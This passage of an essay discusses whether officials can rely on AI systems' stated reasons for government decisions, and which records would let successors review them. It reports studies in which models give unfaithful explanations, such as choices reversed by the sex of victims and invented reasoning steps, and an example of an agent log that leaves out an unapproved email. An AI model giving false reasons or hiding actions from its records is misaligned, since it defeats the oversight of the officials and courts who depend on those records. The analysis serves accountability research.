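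Between 5% and 15% of explanations were bad enough to mislead every reader. In one dilemma, a car could go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. An official who had copied the principle into a manual would have wrongly expected the model to go straight again.

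Readers also cannot easily spot bad explanations. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) describes an earlier study in which people found models' explanations very convincing, but how convincing an explanation was had no relation to how well it helped predict the model's behavior.

Researchers disagree about whether a model has information about its own decisions that other models lack. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation scored 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and also trained each on the same data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own. The studies used different tasks and models,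 so both results could be right. Even if Mayne and colleagues are right, a different model given only the case and the answer can write an explanation nearly as useful as the model's own.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research studies the calculations inside a model, so it can supply evidence that does not depend on what the model writes. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* describes Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found cases where the model was given an answer and made up plausible steps to support it. A map of the internal calculations showed this, though the text gave no sign of it. Such evidence is about as close as anyone has come to an AI equivalent of the revealing email in the census case.

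Doing this for ordinary decisions is much harder. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. One tool answers questions about the activations, another describes them in plain language, and the third breaks them down into recognisable features. An AI agent used each tool to predict whether a given edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Its predictions were no better with any of the tools than when it only read the conversation.

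The tools often detected both the relevant factor and the behaviour, but not the link between them. The plain-language tool's descriptions identified the factor as the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. An official cannot tell from a description that mentions "self-employed" and "refusal" whether the first led to the second.

The same kinds of tools had worked well on models that researchers had trained to have a hidden quirk. Such a quirk stands out because nothing in the prompt accounts for it, whereas an ordinary decision usually depends on something in the file. The negative result covers only tools that read activations. Methods that trace a model's circuits, or alter its internal state and observe the effect, might do better. For now, interpretability tools can help identify which factor to test, but they can't confirm that the reason in a decision record is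 the actual one. An agency that rents a model over the internet would also need the supplier's help, because it has no access to the model's internals.

### People misreport their reasons too

Psychologists have found similar failures in people. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. None of the shoppers mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and when the researchers suggested that it could have mattered, nearly all denied it.

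In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give participants the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing details that only the rejected face had. Psychologists call this choice blindness.

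Nisbett and Wilson thought that people mostly explain their behaviour with general theories about what causes such behaviour, so an observer's guess should be about as accurate as their own explanation. Karvonen and colleagues' comparison between a model and an outsider tests much the same idea. Critics of the stocking study reply that shoppers may have compared the pairs from left to right and favoured the latest one. If so, position was never a consideration they could have reported. Other psychologists, notably Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, argued that people report their thoughts more accurately during a task than afterwards. That would be a reason to prefer a trace to a later explanation, at least for humans.

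The law relies on officials' stated reasons even though these can be inaccurate, and under *Morgan* courts generally do not inquire into what an official was thinking. It would therefore be a double standard to reject an AI's reasons merely because they sometimes miss the true cause. Experiments in which people chose stockings and models answered multiple-choice questions cannot show whether officials or models misreport their reasons more often when they decide grants.

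Unlike an AI, an official has colleagues who heard the discussion, remembers the case and could lose their career over a false reason. Different officials also have different blind spots, whereas one model can apply the same unstated preference to every application in the county. But a tester can make an AI repeat a decision 30 times, with and without a particular document, to see whether the document affects the result. Nobody could make Wilbur Ross repeat his decision to add a citizenship question to the census with and without the Justice Department's letter. If an agency keeps the system in working order, it could check an AI's reasons more thoroughly than anyone has checked a minister's.

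### Is a defensible justification enough?

A government lawyer might argue that administrative law requires only a justification that the agency adopts and that survives scrutiny. On this view, the model's calculations don't matter if a county official reads the refusal, agrees that nine months of accounts are too few under the rules and is willing to defend that in court.

This is a good answer for reviewing a single decision. The ground is lawful, the file supports it, and the applicant knows what to dispute. A court that found no sign of bad faith would probably not inquire further. But in the loan experiment, an official could have defended the rejection and the approval separately, each with a respectable argument about debt, without ever learning that religion had made the difference. An agency that stands behind a reason ought to apply it to everyone it fits. The county could check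 this without understanding the model, by looking for applicants who got a grant with nine months of accounts. Auditing systems, which Caputo prefers to relying on explanations, has the same advantage because an audit can compare many cases.

The lawyer's answer works less well for a successor who wants to continue the old policy. Suppose the recorded reason for 1,000 refusals is that the applicant's accounts covered less than a year. Tests show that the system would have approved 300 of those applicants if they had supplied a full year of accounts, but would still have refused the other 700. Officials who follow the recorded reason will approve all 1,000 when they reapply with the missing months. At $2,000 a grant, the 700 extra grants will cost an unbudgeted $1.4 million.

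The officials might decide that the written rule is the better policy. It is public and lawful, and applicants have been collecting a year of accounts because the county told them to. Holding the county to the rule may be fairer than reproducing whatever the system was doing. But the officials should know that this would be a change in practice, because the rule had mostly not been applied.

They would also want to know what caused the other 700 refusals. If the system had detected signs of invented businesses, the officials would now be paying the fraudsters. If it had relied on a faulty tax database, it had wrongly refused all 700 people, and dropping the accounts requirement would not have helped them.

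## Whether a human must do the reasoning

An official who adopts an AI's reason for refusing a grant may have checked it against the application or only signed the refusal letter. The letter looks the same either way. American lawyers disagree about whether the difference matters legally. They have argued mostly about federal rules, because agencies have begun to draft those with AI.

### Rules drafted in minutes

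In the summer of 2025, the Washington Post obtained a slide deck in which DOGE proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations. Dooling's *Use Cases, Humans in the Loop, and Other Sleights of Hand* reports that the plan needed only 7% of the usual human involvement and gave lawyers 30 minutes for each proposed and final rule. Ascher and Lewis's *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* adds that a person would spend 12 minutes reviewing an AI's proposal to repeal a rule and 0.01 seconds on each public comment. At that speed, one official would finish the 700,000 comments on the 2024 particle limit in just under two hours.

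DOGE expected many repeals in late 2025, but they did not arrive on time. The Department of Transportation then made its own plan to write proposed rules with a version of Google's Gemini. "We want good enough," its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told staff, according to ProPublica. Undark (2026) reports that Zerzan wanted rules to go from idea to a complete draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Particle News' *Trump Administration Moves to Use Google's Gemini to Draft Transportation Rules* adds that the department hoped Gemini would do 80% to 90% of the drafting, and had already used AI to draft an aviation rule it had not yet published.

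Other agencies use AI for narrower jobs. The Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to rescind and drafts the documents (Ascher, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, 2026). The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a proposed rule (Society of Environmental Journalists, *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, 2026). Agencies delegated this kind of work long before they had language models. The law professor Cary Coglianese recalls contractors who photocopied comments, cut them up and sorted the pieces by topic (GovExec, *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*).

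The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, tested fuller delegation by having a model draft a final rule that the Department of Transportation had already written. AEI's *AI-Generated Regulation* (2025) found the draft cursory and too sensitive to the number of commenters who took a position, rather than the quality of their evidence. The model did better at summarising comments. Current models are much stronger than those of January 2025, so repeating the test might well produce a respectable draft.

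Agencies have disclosed little about how they use AI to write rules. Their inventories list tools but generally don't show whether a tool helped write a particular rule. The Department of Veterans Affairs hinted that it had used AI in one rule but would not describe that use. The public learned of the two most ambitious plans from a leaked slide deck and notes of internal meetings. An executive order from President Trump's first term tells agencies to disclose relevant information about their use of AI. Jones and Ünel, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, propose that agencies also publish which model they used, at what stage, with what inputs, and how staff reviewed the results. That list would also suit a successor well, though Jones and Ünel propose it to promote public trust.

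### What the agency owes

Bridget Dooling, a law professor, takes the strictest view. Her argument in *Ghostwriting the Government* (Dooling, 2025) and her later essay has three premises:

1. An agency has a duty to reason, and publishing a document full of reasons is not enough to fulfil it.
2. Writing is part of reasoning, because people discover the problems in a position when they try to write it down.
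3. Editing another writer's draft is no substitute, because a busy official will be tempted to accept the way the draft frames the question.

If all three are true, an agency that publishes an AI's justification breaches its duty even when every sentence is sound. Having a person check or approve what the system produces (a "human in the loop") would not prevent the breach.

An obvious objection is that cabinet secretaries do not write their own rules. Dooling answers that a rule is the product of the whole agency, so staff may draft it, but contractors, lobbyists and machines may not. This answer is stronger than it may sound, because a staff member who drafts a rule has had to think about it and is usually available to answer questions. The third premise is harder to accept. It is probably true of an editor who has only 30 minutes, but a good editor can examine a draft closely and may think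 harder about it than a tired author did.

Jordan Ascher and John Lewis, of the legal group Governing for Impact, would let agencies use AI to help with a rule, but would not let officials rubber-stamp the result. They rely partly on the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets an agency issue a rule only "after consideration of the relevant matter presented". They argue that an agency has not met that condition if nobody there considered the comments. They also point out that courts already make agencies explain the assumptions behind their mathematical models. An agency that relied on a language model would similarly have to explain how it chose the model, what it asked the model and why it trusted the answers.

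Ascher and Lewis's most unusual argument is about prejudgment: an AI instructed to defend a repeal might be unable to concede that a commenter had found a serious flaw, whereas even a stubborn official remains free to change their mind. A court can disqualify an official who has an "unalterably closed mind", but Ascher and Lewis know of no case in which a challenger has proved this.

Jack Jones and Burçin Ünel, of New York University's Institute for Policy Integrity, expect courts to pay less attention to how an agency reached its reasons. If a rule shows that the evidence was weighed, alternatives were considered and the important comments were answered, they think a court is unlikely to ask how the agency used AI, unless something else makes the judges suspicious. They also have a less idealized view of how people make rules. Companies and interest groups often comment mainly to preserve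 arguments for a lawsuit, and agencies have often largely settled a rule before they ask for comments.

Jones and Ünel still see a legal difference between two ways of using AI. An agency could ask a model for three possible safety standards, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, and choose one. Or it could ask for a single standard and adopt it. In the second case, the agency may have failed to consider alternatives, which would be a fault even if no AI were involved.

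Dooling could accept most of this and keep her position, because Jones and Ünel are mainly predicting what judges will notice, and an agency can breach a duty without anybody noticing. They disagree over whether the statute requires a process of thought or only a result that looks as if it came from one.

Coglianese thinks the important question is whether AI makes the decision better or worse. In *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, he describes asking ChatGPT whether the EPA should tighten its limit on ozone. It confidently recommended a cut from 70 parts per billion to 60. The head of the EPA could not lawfully rely on that answer alone, because the agency would still have to study the health evidence and compare the effects of different limits. But Coglianese sees nothing inherently unlawful in relying on a tool that tests have shown to be reliable. If a tool demonstrably outperformed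 the agency's staff, he thinks deliberately refusing to use it would almost certainly be arbitrary.

This test suits repeated decisions better than single ones. The EPA essentially sets one national standard for each pollutant, so nobody can count how often a model gets such standards right. The county decides thousands of similar applications and could check whether its system reads incomes correctly. Checking whether the system is right about who deserves help would be harder, because officials would first have to agree on the correct answers.

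In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Orbea and Froude propose a compromise in which courts would examine an agency's use of AI more closely where Congress left the agency many value judgments, where AI wrote or analysed something substantial, and where people's rights or safety were at stake. Using AI to summarise documents under a narrow statute would receive much less scrutiny.

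### A warning about textualist judges

Adam Crews doubts that courts will take up many of these ideas. In *Agencies, Not Courts, Should Develop Administrative Common Law for AI*, he notes that judges invented much of American administrative law in the 1960s and 1970s. Today's judges prefer to follow the wording of statutes, and will ask where the statute supports such ideas.

His example is *Portland Cement* (1973), in which the D.C. Circuit said that an agency may not base a rule on data known only to itself. Justice Kavanaugh, when he was a judge on that court, wrote that this disclosure requirement is inconsistent with the Act's text. He also thought it conflicted with *Vermont Yankee* (1978), in which the Supreme Court told judges not to add procedures that Congress had not required. A challenger might argue that the requirement covers an AI's forecasts, or even the prompts that produced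 them, but asking for the prompts might persuade the Supreme Court to abolish the requirement altogether.

Crews would let agencies develop their own practices and have courts enforce those that become customary. Courts came to treat 30 days as the shortest normal period for public comments in much this way, after an advisory body had long recommended it. Dooling and Ascher, in *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between*, ask what happens before such customs form, and what courts should do if an overstretched civil service settles into bad habits. Those are fair questions, since agencies could easily start a custom of not disclosing AI use.

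His warning weakens the case for a duty of disclosure more than the case for a duty of consideration, because the word "consideration" is in the statute. The statute does not say that a human must do the considering, but in 1946 only humans could, and Dooling and Ascher report Tara Aida's argument that Congress wrote the procedure with people in mind. A judge who interprets statutes as they were understood when enacted might find that argument persuasive.

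### "The one who decides must hear"

For decisions about individuals, lawyers can turn to an older rule from a case about the Kansas City stockyards. In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture lowered the fees that agents there could charge for buying and selling livestock. The agents alleged that the Secretary had not heard or read any of the evidence and knew about the case only from talking to his staff. An acting secretary had heard the oral argument, but the Secretary signed the order.

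In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes held for the Supreme Court that these allegations, if true, made the order void. "The one who decides must hear," he wrote. Assistants could take, sift and analyse evidence, but the official who made the decision had to consider and appraise it. Hughes explained that courts defer to an official's findings because they assume the official has considered the evidence conscientiously.

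If the county's AI system read the applications and an official signed the refusals without reading them, the official responsible for each decision would not have considered the evidence. The livestock agents alleged much the same division of work.

The rule in *Morgan* would not automatically cover every small grant, because the statute in that case required a "full hearing" and Hughes distinguished such proceedings from ordinary executive business. He also left open whether the Secretary could have handed the whole decision to an assistant, who would have heard the case and signed the order. If a legislature clearly authorised an AI system to decide, a court might find that *Morgan* did not require a human to hear the case.

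The rule is also very hard to enforce. In 1936 the government argued that courts should presume officials to be conscientious, and that agencies would be paralysed if every losing party could question them. Lawyers call this the presumption of regularity, and it holds unless there is clear evidence that officials did not do their jobs properly. Hughes replied that an official's statement that he had considered the record could not settle the matter, because officials could then satisfy the statute "by mere assertion". The Court cancelled the order two years later because the agents had not received a full hearing.

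But when the dispute returned to the Supreme Court for a fourth time, in *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Court protected the Secretary. A trial court had let the agents question him about how he had studied a record of 1,340 printed pages and thousands more pages of exhibits. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the Secretary should never have faced those questions. A challenger can therefore rarely ask whether an official fulfilled the duty to consider the evidence.

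Software might make the duty easier to enforce. Suppose the county's system logged that an official had a 40-page application open for nine seconds before approving the refusal. The applicant could cite that log without questioning the official. The county would argue that such logs are outside the administrative record and that looking at them is another way of probing an official's mind. Dooling and Ascher list the presumption of regularity and the record rule among the unsettled questions about AI.

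### How much a signature is worth

People tend to accept a machine's output without enough critical thought, which psychologists call automation bias. To measure the effect, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 breast scans, each shown with a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023). The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced group, the figure fell from 82% to about 46%.

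These were specialists doing their own job, in a study where they knew somebody would look at their answers. Grading scans is still quite different from judging a written reason, and a grant official has no scan to look at. The official's task may be easier if the stated reason is a simple fact, such as the number of months the accounts cover.

Research on government staff is more reassuring about machines. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction that contradicted other evidence when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because a scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits had recently shaken the Dutch government. But the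 result fits Ascher's view that managers have always faced this risk with junior staff. A supervisor who signs whatever a trusted colleague drafts will probably do the same with an AI's drafts.

Suppose that 100 of the county's 1,000 refusals rest on a faulty reason, and that officials never reject a good one. If they catch 80 of the faulty reasons, they will sign 920 refusals, of which 20, or about 2%, are faulty. If they catch only 10, they will sign 990, of which 90, or about 9%, are faulty. In the second case a successor learns almost nothing from the signature, because 10% of the refusals were faulty before anybody reviewed them.

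A successor cannot tell the two cases apart from the signatures. The number of refusals that officials sent back helps a little, although a low number could also mean the system made few mistakes. A better test would be to slip some refusals with deliberately faulty reasons into the officials' queue, count how many they catch, and withdraw any they miss before anyone receives a letter. The county could then file the catch rate with the year's decisions.

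Officials would also catch more errors if the amount of checking were manageable. Ascher argues that an agency should use only as much AI as its staff have time to review, and none where checking the output takes as much work as producing it. A lawyer can easily check a model's claim that a rule is consistent with one court decision, but not its claim that the rule is consistent with every relevant decision. In the county, an official can confirm in a minute that an applicant's accounts cover nine months, but has to read the whole application to confirm that the system overlooked nothing important.

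Ascher would also show reviewers the prompt used to produce each draft. A reviewer who saw that someone had asked for "the best grounds for refusing this application" would read the draft differently.

### Who still knows the reasons

A court need not decide who did the reasoning if the published reasons are good enough. But the answer would matter from the first day to the four officials taking over from the county's system. If their colleagues had worked through the refusals, the officials could ask them why irregular incomes had worried everyone in the third year, which cases had seemed unfair, and what the office had tried before. Some of that knowledge is never written down. If their colleagues had only signed the refusals, they would know little more than the officials, who would have to rely on the files. Michael McDonald was in the same position as those signers when humanities grants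 were cancelled in his name.

Human reasoning and a good record can therefore partly replace each other. An agency whose staff do the reasoning can manage with a mediocre record, at least until those staff retire. If staff only approve what a system writes, the agency needs a much better record but is less likely to notice when the record is wrong, especially if staff lose their analytical skills through disuse, as Ascher warns they may.

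Dooling's rule would keep the knowledge with people, but few offices could handle the work. If officials had to write every refusal themselves, the county would save little by having the system. A legislature could reasonably require a minister to reason personally about a national safety standard without requiring an official to do so for each of 10,000 small grants.

The county could still keep some of the benefit by having its officials decide 200 of those 10,000 applications from scratch each year and write their own reasons before seeing the system's. At an hour each, this would take one person about five weeks. The officials would stay in practice, and they could investigate any case where their answer differed from the system's while the system was still running.

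## Proposed formats for records of AI decisions

Officials who decide 200 of the county's 10,000 applications themselves will know those cases well. For the other 9,800, a successor depends on what the AI system and its operators wrote down, and the law gives little guidance on what they should record. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events once the Act's postponed duties apply. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a given claim about a system. An international standard for such logs was still a final draft in September 2026.

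Three proposals borrow from administrative law to fill the gap. They differ mainly in whether they would document the whole process of building and using a system, the system itself, or each decision it makes.

### Records of the whole process

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, start from English administrative law, in which judges mostly examine how officials reached a decision. The judges ask whether the officials considered everything relevant, ignored everything irrelevant and had their facts right. A judge could ask the same about a decision made with AI without understanding the model's calculations. The judge would only need to know which factors the designers chose, what data they trained the model on and what information it received in the case. Cobbe and colleagues call a process "reviewable" if its operators keep the records needed for such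 an examination, and they intend this for companies as well as governments.

They divide the process into four stages:

- **Commissioning.** Managers record why they want the system, what it will replace, what risks they assessed and what they agreed with suppliers. Minutes of board meetings can be part of this.
- **Model building.** Developers record where the data came from, which methods they tried and dropped, and how they tested the result. They also record their stand-ins for things they could not measure, such as school grades for a student's future success.
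- **Decision-making.** The organisation keeps the inputs and outputs, the instructions to staff, what the human users did, and what happened to the person afterwards.
- **Investigation.** Anyone who audits the system records why they did so, what they found and what changed as a result.

Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what people actually do at the decision-making stage, because daily practice often departs from written procedure.

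With records like these, the county's officials would have a good chance of learning whether somebody had ordered savings in the third year, since the order might appear in meeting minutes. The notes on abandoned methods would help them continue the work without repeating a failed idea. Before reversing a decision, they could look up its consequences. But for a single refusal, they would find only the inputs, the output and whatever explanation the operators happened to save.

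Cobbe and colleagues propose that an organisation ask who is likely to demand an account of each step, and keep what those people would need. They advise against recording everything because it would take a great deal of storage, expose private information and overwhelm the reader. They list elected representatives, courts, regulators, professional peers and the public as likely audiences. An organisation using this approach could easily forget an official who takes over the work ten years later, because nobody owes that official an account.

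The framework also leaves the format of the records to later work. In a survey by Chappidi and colleagues, who include two of the framework's creators, only 15% of respondents thought their organisation was failing to record something it should or would like to record. These organisations may keep good records, or the respondents may not yet have needed the missing ones.

### A file on each system

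Caputo would require an agency to compile a "Model and System Dossier" for every AI system it relies on to make rules or decide cases. The Dossier would become part of the administrative record, so people who sued could attack its gaps. It would be longer for systems that affect people's rights than for one that sorts the post. He suggests nine elements:

1. What the system does, whether a human reviews its outputs, and whether the reviewers ever use their power to disagree.
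2. The data used to train it and the data it processes in operation.
3. How well it performs, with separate results for different groups and types of case.
4. How testers tried to make it fail, and which weaknesses the agency left unrepaired.
5. How the agency will notice if its behaviour drifts.
6. What anyone can reconstruct about an individual decision, and the known limits of such explanations.
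7. What has changed in the system over time, and why.
8. Who is responsible for it and who may authorise changes.
9. What the supplier lets the agency inspect, and what it keeps secret.

The seventh element, the log of changes, would be the most valuable to the county. If an update caused the extra refusals, officials could find its date and purpose in the log and then identify the decisions made after it.

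Caputo proposes this file because he thinks the alternative, requiring agencies to explain each AI-assisted decision in terms a court can follow, invites post hoc rationalisation. In his view, such explanations would show that the agency "can tell a good story about the system's outputs", but not that the system works. The experiments in which models left out the hints that had changed their answers give this view some support.

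He would have courts practise "deference to audit" instead. If an agency had compiled the Dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent confirmation that the system met the required standards, a court would presume that the technical side of the agency's decision was reasonable. A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed, but not merely by arguing that AI is untrustworthy. Agencies' own audit units would check the systems first. Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, would provide outside checks, and a central office would review the systems with the greatest impact.

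A file on the system does not record why it decided a particular case as it did. If an audit found that the county's system was right 98% of the time, about 20,000 of every million decisions would be wrong, and an official looking at one refusal could not tell from the audit whether it was among them.

Caputo partly answers this elsewhere in his article. He wants agencies to send people individual explanations that, for example, name the medical evidence a disability claim lacked. To guard against invented reasons, he would check that each explanation cites real evidence in the file and test the stated factors on similar cases. These safeguards are sensible but require a record of each decision, while the Dossier only has to describe what kinds of explanation are available.

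The Dossier would therefore help the county's officials judge whether the old method was sound and trace the effects of a faulty version. It would also contain much of the information they needed to keep running the system. But error rates and data sources would not give them a policy to follow if they had to decide applications themselves.

### When an update amounts to a new rule

An agency that changes a written rule must usually consult the public first. It can change an AI system's behaviour just as much by installing an update. Caputo would therefore require extra steps after a "material" change, and lists four signs of one:

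- The approval rate moves by more than an amount fixed in advance, or the pattern of results shifts.
- Different factors drive the results, such as medical evidence instead of work history.
- The change affects some groups differently from others.
- The agency replaces the system's basic design.

The agency would have to update the Dossier, announce the change and explain its expected effect. That is less work than a full public consultation, but it would stop an agency from changing its policy silently.

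Much depends on what the agency measures. Suppose one in ten of the county's applicants is self-employed and the system refuses 15% of every group. An update then doubles the refusal rate for the self-employed to 30%. The overall rate barely moves:

0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 30% = 16.5%

An alarm triggered by a five-point rise in the overall rate would miss this. The county would have to track the self-employed separately, which it might not think to do, since agencies usually watch groups that discrimination law protects.

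Caputo suggests detecting changes in a model's reasoning by comparing its internal activations on a fixed set of cases before and after an update. This looks premature, because Karvonen and colleagues got poor results with tools that read activations. A simpler precaution would be to run both versions on the same few thousand old applications and look for what the applications with different results have in common.

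It is unclear whether courts could impose such a duty without a new statute. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court held that judges may not require public consultation on a changed interpretation when the Administrative Procedure Act does not. Caputo replies that an agency whose update alters the standard it applies has in effect amended its rule, so it should follow the Act's procedure for amending rules. An agency might answer that it never had such a rule, only a series of individual decisions, and that the Supreme Court let the Securities and Exchange Commission make policy that way in *Chenery* (1947). Congress could settle the matter by passing a statute that defines a material change.

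### A record for each decision

Brandes asks what the record of one decision must contain to be useful to someone who was not there. The proposal covers only unsettled matters, such as those where the evidence conflicted or the rule called for judgment. If a rule settles a case mechanically, an ordinary log is enough.

Brandes calls a record "sufficient" if it is true and a reader can use it and the items it cites to explain the decision, tell what people may rely on it for, work through it again (or see exactly why that is impossible), and challenge it. Ten questions follow from these uses. The answers below are invented for one of the county's refusals.

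| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What did somebody claim, and who? | The applicant said she qualified for a hardship grant. |
| Why was the answer not already clear? | Her accounts were incomplete, but officials may make exceptions. |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Her application, nine months of accounts and her last tax return. |
| Who or what decided? | Version 4.2 of the grants system, under powers held by the head of grants. |
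| Which rule applied, and how? | Rule 12 asks for a year of accounts, and nothing in her file justified an exception. |
| What was the result, and how far does it extend? | Refusal of this application only. She may apply again at any time. |
| What does the result not establish? | That she was dishonest, or that she was not in hardship. |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | Rule 12 remains in force and no further accounts exist. |
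| Can anyone derive the result again? | Yes for the number of months. The judgment about an exception might come out differently. |
| How can someone challenge it? | By sending more accounts, or by asking an official to reconsider the exception. |

Brandes defends each question by imagining a record that does not answer it. If the county's record did not state what the refusal left open, for example, another office might treat the refusal as a finding of fraud. In one of Brandes's own examples, a marketing team asks to use a photograph on a campaign website and in paid advertising. The reviewer allows it only on the website, in three countries, for six months. A colleague who later saw only the word "released" might put the picture in an advertisement.

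This format is most useful for review, because an official can compare the rule with the evidence and check whether the result follows. It also helps with reversal, since if the county repealed Rule 12, officials could search the records for every refusal that depended on it. It is less useful for continuing the work, because officials would know how to treat the next applicant with nine months of accounts but not why the county wanted twelve. None of the questions covers who has since relied on the decision or which alternatives the decision-maker rejected, although some older formats for recording design choices include rejected alternatives.

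### What a computer can check

Brandes separates four properties of a record:

- **Conformance** means that the record has the right form, with the required fields filled in and no contradictions between them. A computer can check this.
- **Adequacy** takes a reader to judge, because an automatic check of one record cannot tell a specific answer from a stock phrase.
- **Fidelity** takes evidence from outside the record.
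- **Merits** concern whether the decision was right. A sufficient record can document a wrong decision, and may be what allows somebody to find the mistake.

Brandes wrote three fictional records to show how little a check of form can detect. They covered a label in a dataset, the release of a photograph and a change to a clinical trial's registration. Brandes then made 164 copies of them, each with one defect. A standard program that compares a record with its template rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required section. It accepted the other 113, which had blank answers, missing specialised fields or entries that contradicted each other. Three further checks caught all 113.

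Brandes designed both the defects and the checks, and warns that the totals do not predict how many mistakes the checks would catch in real records. Two other results are more informative. The standard program accepted a record in which all 19 fields that answer the ten questions were blank. Five sample records that Brandes had published earlier also passed every check, although their text was boilerplate that gave the same route of challenge for a dispute over a label as for a decision to admit a piece of software.

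Real records had similar faults. Brandes applied the ten questions to the public database of statements that online platforms issue under the Digital Services Act. The database's format allows a full answer to four questions and a partial answer to two. It has no place for answers to the other four: why the matter was unsettled, what the result depends on, whether anyone can reproduce it, and how to challenge it.

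In a sample of 25 statements from 25 platforms, only two used free text to address any of those four questions. One platform had filled the compulsory field for the facts with "VIDE", the French for "empty". Another admitted that it had used the date of the decision as the date of the content so that it could upload the statement. The sample does not support broad generalisation, because 23 of the statements came from a single day. They are also the public versions, which leave out the redress information that users must receive. No one has tested whether real readers do better with a sufficient record than with an ordinary one.

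### Why a false record passes every check

Brandes also falsified one of the fictional records. In the true version, two people voted for a label and one voted against it, and a computer's suggestion matched the minority vote. In the false version, everyone agreed. The false version passed all four checks, and a reader would have found it adequate.

A better check of the record alone would not have helped, because any check that uses only the record has the same text to work from whether or not the events happened, so its outcome must be the same. Zhao proves a similar result for claims about AI agents, such as a firm's claim that a person approves every email its agent sends. If the agent's log lists two emails, both approved, the agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out. The log is identical in both cases, so nobody can confirm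 the firm's claim by reading it.

Many systems protect records against tampering with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a code calculated from the one before, so that altering an old entry breaks the chain. But verification does not detect that the newest entries are missing, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) crashed a database that confirmed each decision before saving it permanently. Over five runs, seven decisions that users had already received disappeared, and every chain still passed verification.

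Zhao proposes adding a second record from someone the audited organisation's AI team does not control, such as the people who run its mail server. In an experiment Zhao cites, a hash chain on an agent's own log exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the agent's software exposed all 28.

The county could compare its system's records with the tax office's log of requests and the bank's list of payments. This would show officials whether the system had consulted an applicant's tax return, but not whether it refused her because of her short accounts. Outside records cover only events, so somebody would still have to test the reason by running the system again with different facts.

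An honest record makes a mistake much easier to find and correct. Brandes wrote a record in which a system flagged a change to a clinical trial under a rule that applied only after enrolment had begun, although the evidence listed in the record showed that the change came earlier. The record passed every check, but a reader could apply the rule to that evidence, find the error and correct the decision.

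### What the records cost

The three formats overlap less than they may seem to, and their costs grow in different ways.

| | Reviewability | Model and System Dossier | Record sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit recorded | The whole process, from commissioning to investigation | One AI system and its successive versions | One decision on an unsettled matter |
| Who writes it | Managers, developers and users, each for their own steps | The agency, with information from its supplier | The person or system with authority to decide |
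| What a computer can check | Whether the chosen logs and documents exist | Whether all the elements are there, and whether repeated tests give the same results | Whether the answers are filled in and consistent |
| Cost at millions of decisions | Mostly fixed for building the system, but logs of its use keep growing | Mostly fixed, with new tests after each material change | Grows with each decision, mainly because somebody must check the answers |

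Writing and storing the records should be affordable. The Digital Services Act database listed more than 4.7 billion statements in November 2026. Shaw also measured a safer design, which permanently saves a record of each decision before releasing the answer. Under light load, saving the record took about 45% of the server's time for each decision. Even so, one customer's system on a single laptop could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second, or a million in under five hours. Those records contained inputs, rule results and version numbers rather than full reasons, but a million written statements of 3,000 words each would take up only about 20 gigabytes. Keeping every applicant's documents and a working copy of each old model would cost more.

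Reading the records takes the most work. If an official needed ten minutes for each record, reading a million would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work for 100 people.

*TRACE* (2026) proposes a format for recording AI agents' reasoning. It limits the work involved by doing more only where the stakes, warning signs and budget justify it. This is reasonable for a single decision, but it could leave the least detailed records for small, routine refusals, which is where the county's problem arose.

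The county could also explain the case for Rule 12 once, in the file on the system, and have each refusal refer to it by number instead of repeating the same reasons thousands of times. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a format that would provide much of the link between each refusal and that file, since it records the data available for each decision, the version of the model and the thresholds it applied. An official who discovered a fault in version 4.2 could then find every decision that version had made.

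Caputo accepts that his proposal, the Dossier, will succeed only if the cost of auditing grows more slowly than the complexity of the systems. If the two grow together, he says, the Dossier will be one more layer of paperwork. He expects to find out which will happen only if agencies adopt it.

### AI systems that read the records

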